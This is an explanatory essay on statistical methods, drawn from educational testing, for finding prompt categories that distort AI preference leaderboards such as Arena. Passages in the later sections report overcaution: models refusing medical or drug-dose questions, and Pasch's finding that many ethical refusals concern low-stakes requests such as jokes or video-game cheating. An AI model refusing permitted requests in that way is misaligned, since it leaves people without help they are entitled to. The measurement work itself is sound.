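# Detecting Prompt Categories That Distort AI Preference Rankings

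## How votes become a ranking, and what the ranking assumes

A preference leaderboard ranks AI models by how often people choose one model's answers over another's. Most other tests of AI models use a fixed list of questions, each with a known right answer. They suit arithmetic but miss much of what people ask chatbots to do, such as drafting a letter or talking through a decision, because those tasks have no known right answer. A preference leaderboard uses people's votes instead, and a statistical formula turns the votes into one score per model.

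The best-known example is Arena, which researchers at UC Berkeley started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and took its present name in 2026. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard listed 427 models, with scores computed from 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major AI laboratory uses the site and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June. In October, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026) reported that investors had valued the company at $3.1 billion.

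A single score per model has a clear meaning only if votes on different kinds of question reflect the same quality in the models. This assumption is testable, and researchers in educational testing have worked on a closely related problem for decades.

### How Arena collects votes

Each data point is a battle, in which a user sees two models' answers to the same prompt and votes. Users write all the prompts. Arena picks the two models and shows their answers side by side without names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the user can vote for either answer, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with the same pair until they prefer one. They chose comparison over scoring because strangers have no common scoring standard and don't need one to pick the better of two answers.

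The site reveals the models' names as soon as the user votes. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes made while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings, which keeps brand loyalty out of the data. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) specifies that if the user continues after voting, the site draws new models for the next answer.

Users write the prompts, so they also determine the prompt mix, which is the share of battles that each prompt category contributes. A prompt category is a group of prompts with a shared feature, such as a topic or a language. In the votes collected up to January 2024, Chiang and colleagues counted 77% of conversations in English and 5% in Chinese, with every other language below 2%. A moderation tool flagged 3% of requests as unsafe.

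Arena's own decisions also shape the mix. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in July 2025 the company tightened its filter for prompts that users submit repeatedly. The filter keeps a limited number of copies of each such prompt and discards the rest, which removes around 10% of all votes. Arena also drops conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity. In May 2026 Arena made a larger change. It had been converting a tenth of its direct chats, in which a user normally talks to one chosen model, into battles between two random models, and it began counting the votes from those battles. These votes come with earlier conversation attached and lean towards longer queries, harder prompts, coding and instruction following. They include no ties, because Arena uses only the votes that choose one model over the other.

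### From votes to scores

Arena computes its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Each AI model gets one number, its Bradley-Terry score, here written s. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

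Equal scores give a probability of one half. As A's lead grows, the probability climbs towards 1 along an S-shaped curve. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so Chiang and colleagues fix one model's score at zero and measure the others relative to it.

The formula is easier to understand as odds. A's odds of beating B are e raised to the score difference, so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. People's actual votes may not follow this rule. If they prefer A to C only 70% of the time, no three scores can match all three results.

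Choosing the best compromise therefore requires a rule, and the usual one is maximum likelihood. A computer tries a set of scores, works out how probable each recorded vote would be if those scores were true, and multiplies the probabilities together. It then adjusts the scores until the product is as large as possible. Suppose A has won 60 of 100 battles against B. Those votes are about seven and a half times as probable if A's true chance of winning is 60% as if it is 50%, and no other value makes them more probable than 60% does. With only two models, the fit reproduces the observed win rate, but with 427 it has to balance thousands of pairings against one another.

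Arena more often shows pairs of models whose results are still uncertain, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote in inverse proportion to the probability that its pair would be shown. This stops frequent pairings from dominating the scores, but it doesn't correct for frequent kinds of prompt, because the weight depends on which models were compared and not on what the user asked.

For display, Arena stretches the scores onto the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. In Elo points the formula becomes:

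P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is A's lead. A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of decisive votes. The table gives the same conversion for other gaps, including two from the leaderboard of 22 November 2026.

| Lead in Elo points | Expected share of decisive votes |
| --- | --- |
| 7 (first place over second) | 51% |
| 26 (first place over tenth) | 54% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
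| 400 | 91% |

In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil correctly call the rescaling purely cosmetic, but they give the multiplier as 400, which is right only for scores in base-10 logarithms. For the natural-logarithm scores above, the multiplier is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174.

Ties need a convention, because the Bradley-Terry formula assigns them no probability. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update, a blog post from the research group that then ran the site, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model. This makes the percentages slightly harder to interpret. For example, a model that scores 57 out of 100 with 30 ties has won 42 battles and lost 28, so it won 60% of the decisive votes.

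The same post announced that the site was giving up Elo updating, the procedure that gives Elo points their name. Elo updating processes games one at a time. After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls by a constant, K, multiplied by the gap between the actual and predicted results. The order of the games therefore affects the ratings. If two models start with equal ratings, K is 32, and each beats the other once, the winner of the second game finishes about 3 points ahead despite their identical records. Chess federations accept this because players improve and decline, so recent games are better evidence of their current strength. An AI model with fixed weights doesn't improve or decline, and Arena has the complete history of votes, so it can fit all of them at once and ignore their order. Angelopoulos and colleagues add that sequential scores never settle, however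 much data arrives, while scores fitted to all the votes at once do settle if a true set of scores exists.

### One number for every kind of prompt

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for the prompt, so it gives model A the same chance of beating model B whether the user wants a sonnet, a bug fix or advice about a rash. Nobody believes this holds exactly, but the departures matter for a ranking only if they are large and systematic enough to change which model comes out ahead.

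Suppose voters prefer model A's writing and model B's code, and 80% of battles are about writing. An average over all battles can then rank A first, even though voters prefer B for code.

| | A's win rate | Gap in Elo points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing prompts | 60% | A leads by 70 |
| Coding prompts | 30% | B leads by 147 |
| All prompts, 80% writing and 20% coding | 54% | A leads by 28 |
| All prompts, 60% writing and 40% coding | 48% | B leads by 14 |

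With the first mix, A leads the leaderboard by 28 points, which doesn't match the gap between the models in either category. With the second mix, B leads, even though the models and the voters' preferences are the same.

More votes will not expose the problem. After 10,000 battles under the first mix, the 95% confidence interval around A's win rate would run from about 53% to 55%, and A's lead would look secure. Arena publishes such intervals and derives from them a "rank spread", the best and worst place each model could plausibly hold. The intervals describe random variation among votes from a given stream of users. Chiang and colleagues state that, with suitably robust standard errors, the intervals remain valid for whichever scores fit that stream best, even if the Bradley-Terry formula is not true. This is a strength of the method, but it also means that a narrow interval is no evidence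 that one number per model is enough. If the stream changes, the best-fitting scores can change too.

LMSYS encountered this ambiguity early, when it began to score two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 separately. The March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a 49-point gap that implies voters would choose the older version about 57% of the time. LMSYS suggested that users might really prefer the older version, that the comparison might be unfair because the older version had left the site before many newer models arrived, or that users might have changed over the summer in what they asked or how they voted. The scores could not show which explanation was right, so LMSYS put the older version back online. After 1,000 new votes it was still doing well, which counts against the idea that its rating was due to the earlier mix of users. Few leaderboards can settle such doubts by bringing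 old models back for new votes, so a method that works on the votes already collected would be more useful.

### Ability, difficulty and differential item functioning

Examiners face a similar difficulty. They want one mark per pupil, and they must worry that some questions reward something other than the subject. Their starting point is the latent trait, an unobserved quality, such as mathematical ability, that they infer from outcomes. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that explain each outcome by the examinee's latent trait and the properties of the question, or item. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the common two-parameter version:

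P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the pupil's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its slope, which testers also call discrimination. A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of success. The slope determines how strongly a given difference in ability affects the outcome. For a pupil one unit above the difficulty, the chance of success is 73% when the slope is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 62% when it is 0.5. An item with a slope near zero barely measures ability, since strong and weak pupils do about equally well on it. Bradley-Terry uses the same curve, with the opponent's score in place of the difficulty and the slope fixed at 1.

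All of this assumes that pupils of equal ability have equal chances on an item, which is sometimes untrue. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it favours one group over another after the examiner has matched the groups on the trait the test is meant to measure. For example, a mathematics exam might be taken by some pupils who read its language fluently and others who are still learning it. One question is a bare equation, and another puts similar algebra in a long story. In this example, 80% of the fluent readers have high total scores on the exam, compared with 20% of the learners.

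| Question and group | High scorers who solve it | Low scorers who solve it | Whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equation, fluent readers | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Equation, learners | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Story, fluent readers | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Story, learners | 70% | 20% | 30% |

The equation produces a 30-point gap between the groups but has no DIF. Among both high scorers and low scorers, fluent readers and learners solve it equally often, so the whole gap comes from a real difference between the groups in what the exam measures. The story question does have DIF, because learners fall 20 points behind fluent readers with the same total score. A question can also have DIF when two groups solve it equally often, if one group is stronger on the rest of the exam and should have done better. Raw gaps between groups are therefore a poor guide to DIF, so examiners compare pupils of similar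 ability. The simplest way is to match them on total score, as Peh and colleagues describe.

A question that shows DIF may still be fair, depending on what the exam is meant to measure. The story question probably measures reading as well as algebra. If the exam is supposed to certify algebra alone, reading introduces what Peh and colleagues, following the psychologist Samuel Messick, call construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something outside the intended trait. If the exam is supposed to show who can use mathematics at work, reading the problem may be part of what it should measure. Statistics can identify the question, but judging its fairness requires the people who set the exam to state the exam's purpose.

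On a leaderboard, the AI models are like exam takers and the prompt categories are like exam questions. If a model wins more often in every category, by about as much as its overall score predicts, voters simply find it better, just as the stronger group was simply better on the equation. It is suspicious when a model does much better or worse in one category than its results elsewhere predict. Prompts that some models refuse are an obvious place to look, since a model that declines may lose the vote however good its other answers are. Suppose two models split their votes evenly on everything else, but one wins 70% of the battles on medical questions. One score per model can't fit both results, because the even split implies equal scores and the 70% win rate implies a gap of 147 points.

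## Write the votes as a measurement model

Exam methods deal with one pupil answering one question, but a vote compares two models' answers to one prompt. The link between them is the Rasch model, which is the earlier IRT formula with every question's slope fixed at 1. With an AI model in place of the pupil and a prompt in place of the question, model A, with ability θ_A, succeeds on a prompt of difficulty b with probability:

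P(A succeeds) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − b)))

This makes A's odds of success e^(θ_A − b).

### Why a prompt's difficulty cancels

Suppose models A and B answer the same prompt, and the voter picks a winner only if exactly one of them succeeds. Either A succeeds and B fails, or the reverse. If the two results are independent once the difficulty is known, the odds that A is the winner are:

[P(A succeeds) × P(B fails)] / [P(B succeeds) × P(A fails)] = e^(θ_A − b) / e^(θ_B − b) = e^(θ_A − θ_B)

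The difficulty b cancels, leaving the Bradley-Terry formula with abilities as scores. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists this among more than 20 ways to arrive at the formula. In the table below, A's odds of success are three times B's on every prompt.

| Prompt | A succeeds | B succeeds | Both succeed | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Both fail | A's share of decisive votes |
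| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 90% | 75% | 67.5% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 75% |
| Medium | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Hard | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 67.5% | 75% |

Difficulty changes how many votes are decisive, but A wins three-quarters of them in every row.

The cancellation requires both models to have the same slope. If A's chance of success fell faster than B's as prompts got harder, b would stay in the formula and A would do relatively badly on hard prompts.

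Real voters also often choose between two adequate answers, so "exactly one succeeds" is a simplification, but the result doesn't depend on it. The psychometrician David Andrich derived the link in 1978. In *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, he also reaches the same formula from direct comparison. He uses an example from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which a judge in a generous mood thinks better of both handwriting samples, so the mood drops out when the judge compares them. Strict voters and hard prompts likewise affect both answers equally.

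Andrich supports the equivalence with a study from the same year, in which people in four communities responded to statements about stressful life events, one statement at a time. Two groups of students then compared five of the statements in pairs. After an adjustment for the zero point and the unit, both methods put the five statements at equivalent positions on the scale.

For a leaderboard, this narrows down what can go wrong. Suppose each model's performance in category c is its general ability, minus the category's difficulty, plus a model-by-category effect d. Then A's lead over B in that category is:

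(θ_A − θ_B) + (d_A,c − d_B,c)

If medical prompts lower every model's score by 80 Elo points, the ranking doesn't change. But if they lower A's score by 80 points and leave B's unchanged, A's 50-point lead over B becomes a 30-point deficit. Only model-by-category effects can therefore distort the ranking, so it's important to find out what pattern they follow.

### Three hypotheses about a category

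The hypotheses are easiest to write in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that A beats B. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal A's score minus B's.

1. **Same trait, same slope.** The category measures what the reference prompts measure, equally sharply: log-odds = θ_A − θ_B.
2. **Same trait, different slope.** The category measures the same trait more or less sharply: log-odds = a_c(θ_A − θ_B), where the slope a_c is positive. Gaps between models shrink or stretch, but the order holds.
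3. **A second trait.** The category also draws on another quality, φ (phi), with weight k_c: log-odds = a_c(θ_A − θ_B) + k_c(φ_A − φ_B). The order can change.

The table shows each hypothesis for three models, A, B and C, which score 100, 50 and 0 Elo points on the reference prompts. The hypothesis with a different slope uses a slope of 0.5. In the last row, the second trait is willingness to answer, which adds nothing to A's score, 100 points to B's and 70 to C's.

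| Category | A | B | C | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same trait, same slope | 100 | 50 | 0 | 57% | 57% | 64% |
| Same trait, different slope | 50 | 25 | 0 | 54% | 54% | 57% |
| A second trait | 100 | 150 | 70 | 43% | 61% | 54% |

It takes at least three models to reliably tell a change of slope from a second trait. With two models, either could explain a changed gap, unless the order reverses. A change of slope multiplies every gap by the same number. Here the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C on the reference prompts, so the two gaps would stay equal at any other slope, but the second trait makes them unequal. Three models still can't separate the explanations if the second trait rises in step with the first. If willingness added 50 points to A, 25 to B and nothing to C, the scores would be 150, 75 and 0, the same as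 with a slope of 1.5.

The distinction matters because a category with a different slope does little harm to the ranking. Model A is still ahead of model B in every category, so no prompt mix can put B above A as long as every pair of models is compared on the same mix. The mix changes only the size of the lead. With a second trait, the mix can determine which model ranks first.

Slopes probably do vary. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge compare documents that a search engine might return, and they fitted Bradley-Terry scores separately for each query. The judge then answered five yes/no questions about every document, which gave them a common scale. The factor needed to convert a query's scores to that scale ranged from 0.86 at the 5th percentile of queries to 2.72 at the 95th. This evidence comes from an AI judge comparing documents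 rather than people comparing chatbots, but a threefold range is a good reason not to assume equal slopes.

Schmidt and colleagues also point out that Bradley-Terry scores from separate sets of comparisons have no common zero. A model that scores 1,300 on coding and 1,250 on writing isn't necessarily better at coding than at writing. Only its gaps to other models are comparable across the two categories.

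### Where a second trait comes from

In the early 1990s, researchers in educational testing worked out why a question can favour one of two groups matched on ability, an effect called differential item functioning (DIF). Terry Ackerman published one account in 1992, and Shealy and Stout (1993) built a statistical test on a similar account in *A Model-Based Standardization Approach that Separates True Bias/DIF from Group Ability Differences*. Ackerman and Ma (2024) restate the shared idea in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*. DIF appears only when a question draws on a skill that the exam isn't meant to measure and the matched groups differ in that skill.

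An earlier report by the same pair, Shealy and Stout (1991), in *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*, has the exact definitions. It calls the intended skill the target ability, θ, and the unintended one a nuisance determinant, η (eta). For pupils in group g with target ability θ, the chance of success on a question is an average:

T_g(θ) = the average of P(correct | θ, η) over the values of η that occur in group g at that θ

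The question favours whichever group has the higher T at that ability level. The function P is the same for everyone, so two pupils with the same θ and η have the same value of P. The groups differ only in how η is distributed.

This could explain why, in the earlier example, high-scoring fluent readers solved the story question 90% of the time and high-scoring learners 70%. Suppose high scorers solve the question 90% of the time if they understand the story and 50% if they don't. If all the fluent readers understand it but only half the learners do, the learners' average is 70%. The gap disappears if the story is rewritten so that everyone understands it, or if the learners catch up in reading.

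The second-trait formula has the same structure. The term k_c(φ_A − φ_B) is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. Willingness to answer doesn't affect votes on sonnet prompts, because no model refuses to write a sonnet and k_c is zero. It also doesn't affect the order of two equally willing models on medical prompts, because φ_A − φ_B is zero. Willingness can distort the ranking only in categories where voters reward it and the models differ in it.

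Shealy and Stout add that many small biases can accumulate. Each word problem on an exam might disadvantage learners too slightly to detect, yet leave them well behind in total score. Likewise, votes on medical, legal and security prompts might each depend weakly on a second trait. If the trait is the same in all three, its effects add up in the overall ranking.

The account has two limits. First, the second-trait formula, like the two-dimensional model that Ackerman and Ma use, is compensatory, meaning that enough of one trait makes up for a lack of the other. Refusals don't work this way, because skill at explaining medicine can't improve an answer the model never gives. The formula can still describe average results across a category, but not single battles. Second, the method needs some questions that measure only the target ability, so that examiners can match pupils on it. Shealy and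 Stout concede that identifying these questions is "extremely difficult to frame philosophically" and depends mainly on expert opinion or outside data. Choosing reference prompts for a leaderboard poses the same problem.

### Two ways to apply DIF to a leaderboard

The more literal approach treats families of models as the groups and prompts as the questions. It would test, for example, whether one developer's models do worse on a given prompt than equally strong models from other developers.

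Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, with humans as one group and chatbots as the other. They used answers from 931 high school students to a 22-question chemistry test, and from over 4,800 people to the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took both tests 20 times. For each question, the researchers matched humans and chatbots by how many of the other questions they answered correctly.

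Zeinfeld and colleagues tried two standard methods. The Mantel-Haenszel method, which sorts examinees into bands of similar ability and compares the groups within each band, flagged 46 of the 62 questions. Logistic regression, which predicts success from ability and group membership, flagged 20. To check for false alarms, they ran both methods on 50 further datasets per test, with randomly chosen humans in place of the chatbots. Mantel-Haenszel still flagged many questions. Logistic regression flagged none on the entrance exam, but it repeatedly flagged three chemistry questions whose results barely correlated with the rest of the test. They therefore recommend logistic regression, but only for questions that correlate at least moderately with the others.

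The 20 questions that logistic regression flagged were all among the 46 that Mantel-Haenszel flagged, but the two methods disagreed on all 20 about which group had the advantage. The researchers treat this as a sign of noise, but a mislabelled direction is more likely, because noise would not reverse all 20. The mislabelling is probably in the Mantel-Haenszel results, since the regression's directions match the raw success rates in chemistry.

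Those differences are large. On a question that tracks a solution's concentration through several steps, 92% of the chatbots' answers were correct, against 43% of the students'. On a question about gas volumes, which depends on noticing what "measured under the same conditions" implies, the figures were 37% for the chatbots and 78% for the students. Two chemistry experts concluded that chatbots did well where fixed rules apply and badly on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. But the experts knew which group each question favoured and did not examine the unflagged questions, so their explanation is a hypothesis to test on new questions. Zeinfeld and colleagues also caution that some of the DIF may arise because the test measures several skills. The multidimensional account treats such a mix of skills as a cause of DIF, so this would not be a reason to dismiss the differences.

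This approach works poorly for a leaderboard. Most prompts come from one user and appear in one battle, so the models have not all answered the same questions. Model families are also small, and their members can differ greatly, as the older and newer chatbots did. Twenty runs of one chatbot have much the same strengths and weaknesses, so the study's 120 chatbot results are more like six examinees than 120.

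The alternative is to treat categories as conditions across which the models' scores must hold. This reverses the exam analogy: the models are now the things being measured, like Andrich's statements, and each prompt corresponds to a person who responds to them. Andrich explains that if the Rasch model is right, different groups of people should put the same statements at the same relative positions. The groups may differ in their average response, just as categories may differ in difficulty. The groups should also differ systematically, as coding votes and medical votes do. Two random halves of the votes will agree, apart from chance, even if the Rasch model is wrong, so their agreement is not evidence for a single score.

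Leaderboards already have the data for this approach. Each category contains thousands of battles among many models, so a statistical test can compare the models' order and spacing across categories. Prompt-to-Leaderboard goes further and estimates separate scores for every prompt. If a category fails the test, comparing families can then help explain why certain models gained or lost.

### What ties and "both are bad" votes add

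Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that 30–40% of battles in three Arena datasets were draws. How an analyst handles draws can create a slope difference that isn't real.

Some leaderboards, including *Ideation Arena* (2026), where experts compare AI-generated research ideas, count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side, as they do a tie. In the table of easy, medium and hard prompts, A always wins 75% of the decisive votes, a lead of 191 Elo points. If every vote without a winner counts as half a win, A scores 57.5% on the easy prompt and 62.5% on the medium one, so its lead appears to be 53 points on the easy prompt and 89 on the medium one. Difficulty cancels when only decisive votes count, but here it changes A's apparent lead, which looks like a change of slope.

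The half-win convention makes sense if a draw means that the models are about equally good, but Tang and colleagues found little support for that interpretation. They had GPT-4.1 rate the queries in 3,000 battles. Battles on the easiest queries were 37% more likely to end in a draw, and those on the most objective queries were 35% more likely. The gap between the models' ratings hardly affected the chance of a draw, except that the most lopsided tenth of pairings had slightly fewer draws. When the researchers stopped updating ratings after draws, four rating systems predicted results 0.5–3% better on average, even though the results being predicted still included draws.

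One alternative is to give ties their own probability. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe a formula by the statistician Roger Davidson, which sets the three outcomes in these proportions:

A wins : tie : B wins = e^(s_A) : ν e^((s_A + s_B)/2) : e^(s_B)

Here ν (nu) determines how common ties are but doesn't affect A's share of decisive votes, so ties no longer distort the gap. But Ameli and colleagues found that with one ν for all pairs, the formula's errors on Arena's ties exceeded 10%. Letting ν vary between pairs reduced the errors about a hundredfold. Under the Rasch model, the reason may be that ν depends on the prompt as well as the pair. For the two models in the table, it would have to be 5.4 on the easy prompt and 2.3 on the medium one. The safest way to test categories is to fit the votes twice, once using only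 decisive votes and once with a separate ν for each category, and check that both fits give the same answer.

"Both are bad" votes should be modeled separately because they contain information about absolute quality that pairwise wins discard. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) assumes that a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below the voter's threshold for an acceptable answer. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of decisive votes on both recipes and drug doses, but voters reject both answers in 5% of recipe battles and 50% of drug-dose battles. The Bradley-Terry scores would be the same for both categories. Only the "both are bad" votes would show that the models often fail on drug doses, perhaps because both refuse to answer.

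The threshold moves over time, however. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. In 14 pairs that met often in both years, "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, as expected from the cancellation if voters become stricter towards both answers alike. Because the threshold drifts, comparing "both are bad" rates between categories is safe only for votes from the same period, or after a correction. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift from each model's results using the trend in pairs without that model.

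### Slopes that belong to the voters

A category can have a different slope because of who votes in it. *am-ELO* (2025) replaces the fixed slope in the rating formula with a separate slope for each voter. A voter with a high slope reliably picks the stronger model, one with a slope near zero votes almost at random, and one with a negative slope tends to pick the weaker model.

Suppose a third of the voters on legal prompts can't judge the answers and vote at random, while the rest vote as people do on other prompts. A true lead of 100 Elo points would appear as 66, and a lead of 50 as 33. The gaps shrink almost in proportion, so the category appears to have a slope of about two-thirds, even though the models haven't changed.

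Differences among voters can also look like a second trait in the models. If people who ask medical questions value caution more than other users do, a cautious model will win more votes in that category even if its answers there are no better than usual. Whether that counts as a distortion depends on whose preferences the leaderboard is supposed to represent.

Comparing the same people's votes in both categories would help separate these explanations. If their votes have the same slope on legal prompts as on others, the difference probably comes from the other people who vote on legal prompts. If their slope changes, the cause is more likely to be the prompts or the voters' knowledge of the subject. Arena's public log for 2023 and 2024 makes this comparison possible because it includes a coded identifier for each voter. Chen and colleagues used the log to follow 24,508 identifiers for at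 least a month each. The identifiers come from network addresses, so one may cover several people in an office, and one person may have several.

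## Sort prompts into categories without using the outcome

Each battle's category should depend only on what the user asked. If it also depends on how the models answered, the sorting itself can create a difference between models or exaggerate a small one.

### Ways to label a prompt

The platform's own labels are the easiest to get. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* explains that for categories such as creative writing, Arena writes a checklist and a language model judges whether each prompt meets it. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) used a language model to check over a million prompts against seven criteria, including specificity, domain knowledge and problem-solving. About 20% met at least six and entered the "hard prompts" category. In November 2025, Arena added an Expert category, which covers 5.5% of prompts, and eight occupational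 categories, including medicine and law.

These tags describe subject and difficulty, but they don't isolate the prompts that models refuse. A medicine tag covers both a question about migraines and one about fatal doses. The categories also overlap. LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories* explains that a message can carry several tags or none. A hard coding prompt counts towards both the coding and the hard-prompt rankings, so those rankings agree partly because they share votes. A cleaner comparison is between battles that have a tag and battles that don't.

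A rival leaderboard publishes the exact instructions for its classifier. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) lists 14 task types, including one for adversarial prompts, such as a request for ways to hack into a boss's computer. The classifier is given only the prompt, and outsiders can reproduce its labels. But it assigns each prompt a single task type, so a request to write malware must be labeled either coding or adversarial.

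Topic clustering doesn't need a list of categories in advance. A program converts each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning and groups prompts with similar numbers. A language model then names the groups. The Chatbot Arena paper reports 600 clusters found this way. The method can reveal subjects nobody thought to look for, but it may put a question about how locks work in the same cluster as one about breaking into a neighbour's house.

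Language is less open to dispute. Arena detects it with a program called Polyglot, and the result is a poor guide only when a prompt in one language calls for a response in another, such as an English request for a poem in Korean.

Moderation flags can miss most of the prompts relevant to a study of refusals, even though they seem the closest fit because they cover violence, hate, self-harm, sexual content and crime. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the prompts behind 2,655 answers in which a model had refused on ethical grounds. The tool flagged only 30% of the prompts. The others often involved low-stakes requests, such as lighthearted jokes or cheating in video games.

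### How labelling errors hide a difference

A labeller's precision is the share of the prompts it puts in a category that belong there, and its recall is the share of all prompts belonging there that it finds. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports both for the instruction-following category, before and after the company replaced its labelling model. Precision rose from 57% to 89% and recall fell from 89% to 70%, so the category shrank.

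Low precision pulls a category's results towards those of all other prompts. If the errors have nothing to do with which model wins, then:

win rate in the labelled category = precision × true win rate in the category + (1 − precision) × win rate elsewhere

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of battles that really test instruction following and in 50% of all others. A's true lead in the category is 70 Elo points, but it would appear as 40 points with the old labeller and 62 with the new one. Finding no difference in a badly labelled category is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

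Low recall usually does less harm. It leaves fewer votes to analyse and puts some of the category's prompts in the comparison group, but the prompts labelled as in the category mostly belong there. It can do more harm when the labeller misses a particular kind of prompt. If the labeller finds only the most blatant requests for dangerous information, the measured difference may be larger than the true difference for the whole category.

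LMArena counted a label as correct if at least two of four large language models agreed on it, so its precision figure measures agreement with other AI models. Checking a few hundred labels by hand would show whether people agree too.

### When the answers define the category

Arena's "Exclude Refusal" leaderboard view drops every battle in which a model refused. Arena finds refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I can't assist". An analyst studying refusals might instead keep only those battles. Both choices select battles by the behaviour that voters were judging.

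Suppose models A and B are evenly matched whenever both answer. On questions about drug doses, B always answers but A refuses 20% of the time. When A refuses, it wins only 10% of the battles. The table shows 1,000 decisive votes on these questions.

| Drug-dose battles counted | Battles | A's wins | A's win rate | B's lead in Elo points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,000 | 420 | 42% | 56 |
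| Only those in which a model refused | 200 | 20 | 10% | 382 |
| Only those in which no model refused | 800 | 400 | 50% | 0 |

Drug-dose questions lower A by 56 points relative to B. Keeping only the refusals makes the effect look almost seven times as large, and excluding them makes it disappear.

Selecting on refusals can produce an apparent effect even when the type of prompt makes no difference. If a fault made A refuse 2% of all prompts at random, A would still lose 90% of the battles in which it refused, even though no prompt category would be especially bad for it.

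The selection also gives each pair of models a different set of prompts. A mildly sensitive question is enough to put a battle between two cautious models in the category, but only an extreme one does so for two permissive models. The category's scores therefore don't compare models on the same task.

Arena's coding category has a milder version of this problem, because its rule checks for code in the answers as well as the prompt. If someone asks how to rename a thousand files, the battle may count as coding when a model writes a script but not when both models explain which menu to use.

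### Estimate refusals with a panel of models

The remedy is to sort prompts by how often models in general refuse them, regardless of what happened in the battle. This rate can't be estimated from the vote data, because each battle contains only two models' answers and most prompts appear in only one battle.

The analyst has to send the prompts to a separate, fixed panel of models and count the refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer* describes a dataset with this structure, in which six models responded to the same 939 prompts and each answer is labeled by how the model responded. That dataset consists of prompts that models should refuse. For a leaderboard, the analyst should give the panel the leaderboard's own prompts, including harmless ones that models refuse by mistake.

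A prompt could count as refusal-prone if, say, at least three of ten panel models refuse it. Very small panels are unreliable. If 30% of all models would refuse a prompt, a random panel of five has a 17% chance of including no models that would refuse, compared with 3% for a panel of ten.

The panel should leave out the models under comparison. If A were on it, the category would include more of the prompts that A in particular refuses, and A would look worse than equally cautious models outside the panel. The panel also has to stay the same throughout the study, since newer models may refuse different prompts.

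Collecting ten answers to each of several million prompts would be expensive. It is cheaper to run the panel on a sample and train a classifier to predict the panel's refusal rate from each prompt's text. The classifier can then label the remaining prompts without any answers.

### Pasch's refusal classifier

Pasch built a tool that can be used to count the panel's refusals. It sorts answers into five classes, which separate ethical reasons from technical ones and full refusals from disclaimers, where the model states a reservation but still attempts the task.

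| Class | Example | Share of hand-labelled answers | Share of all answers, by the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Names the capital of France | 40.6% | 87.2% |
| Ethical refusal | Declines to explain how to hack a computer | 17.0% | 2.7% |
| Ethical disclaimer | Warns against gambling, then gives a betting formula | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Technical refusal | Can't give today's gold price without live data | 17.8% | 3.2% |
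| Technical disclaimer | Can't be sure of a football line-up, but suggests one | 21.7% | 5.7% |

Refusals are rare, so Pasch first searched for pairs of answers in which at least one contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "as an AI model". The search found about 6,700 pairs, and Pasch hand-labelled both answers in 1,750 of them. An answer that declined the task but offered an alternative counted as a refusal, and a refusal that gave a technical excuse but also mentioned ethics was labelled as ethical.

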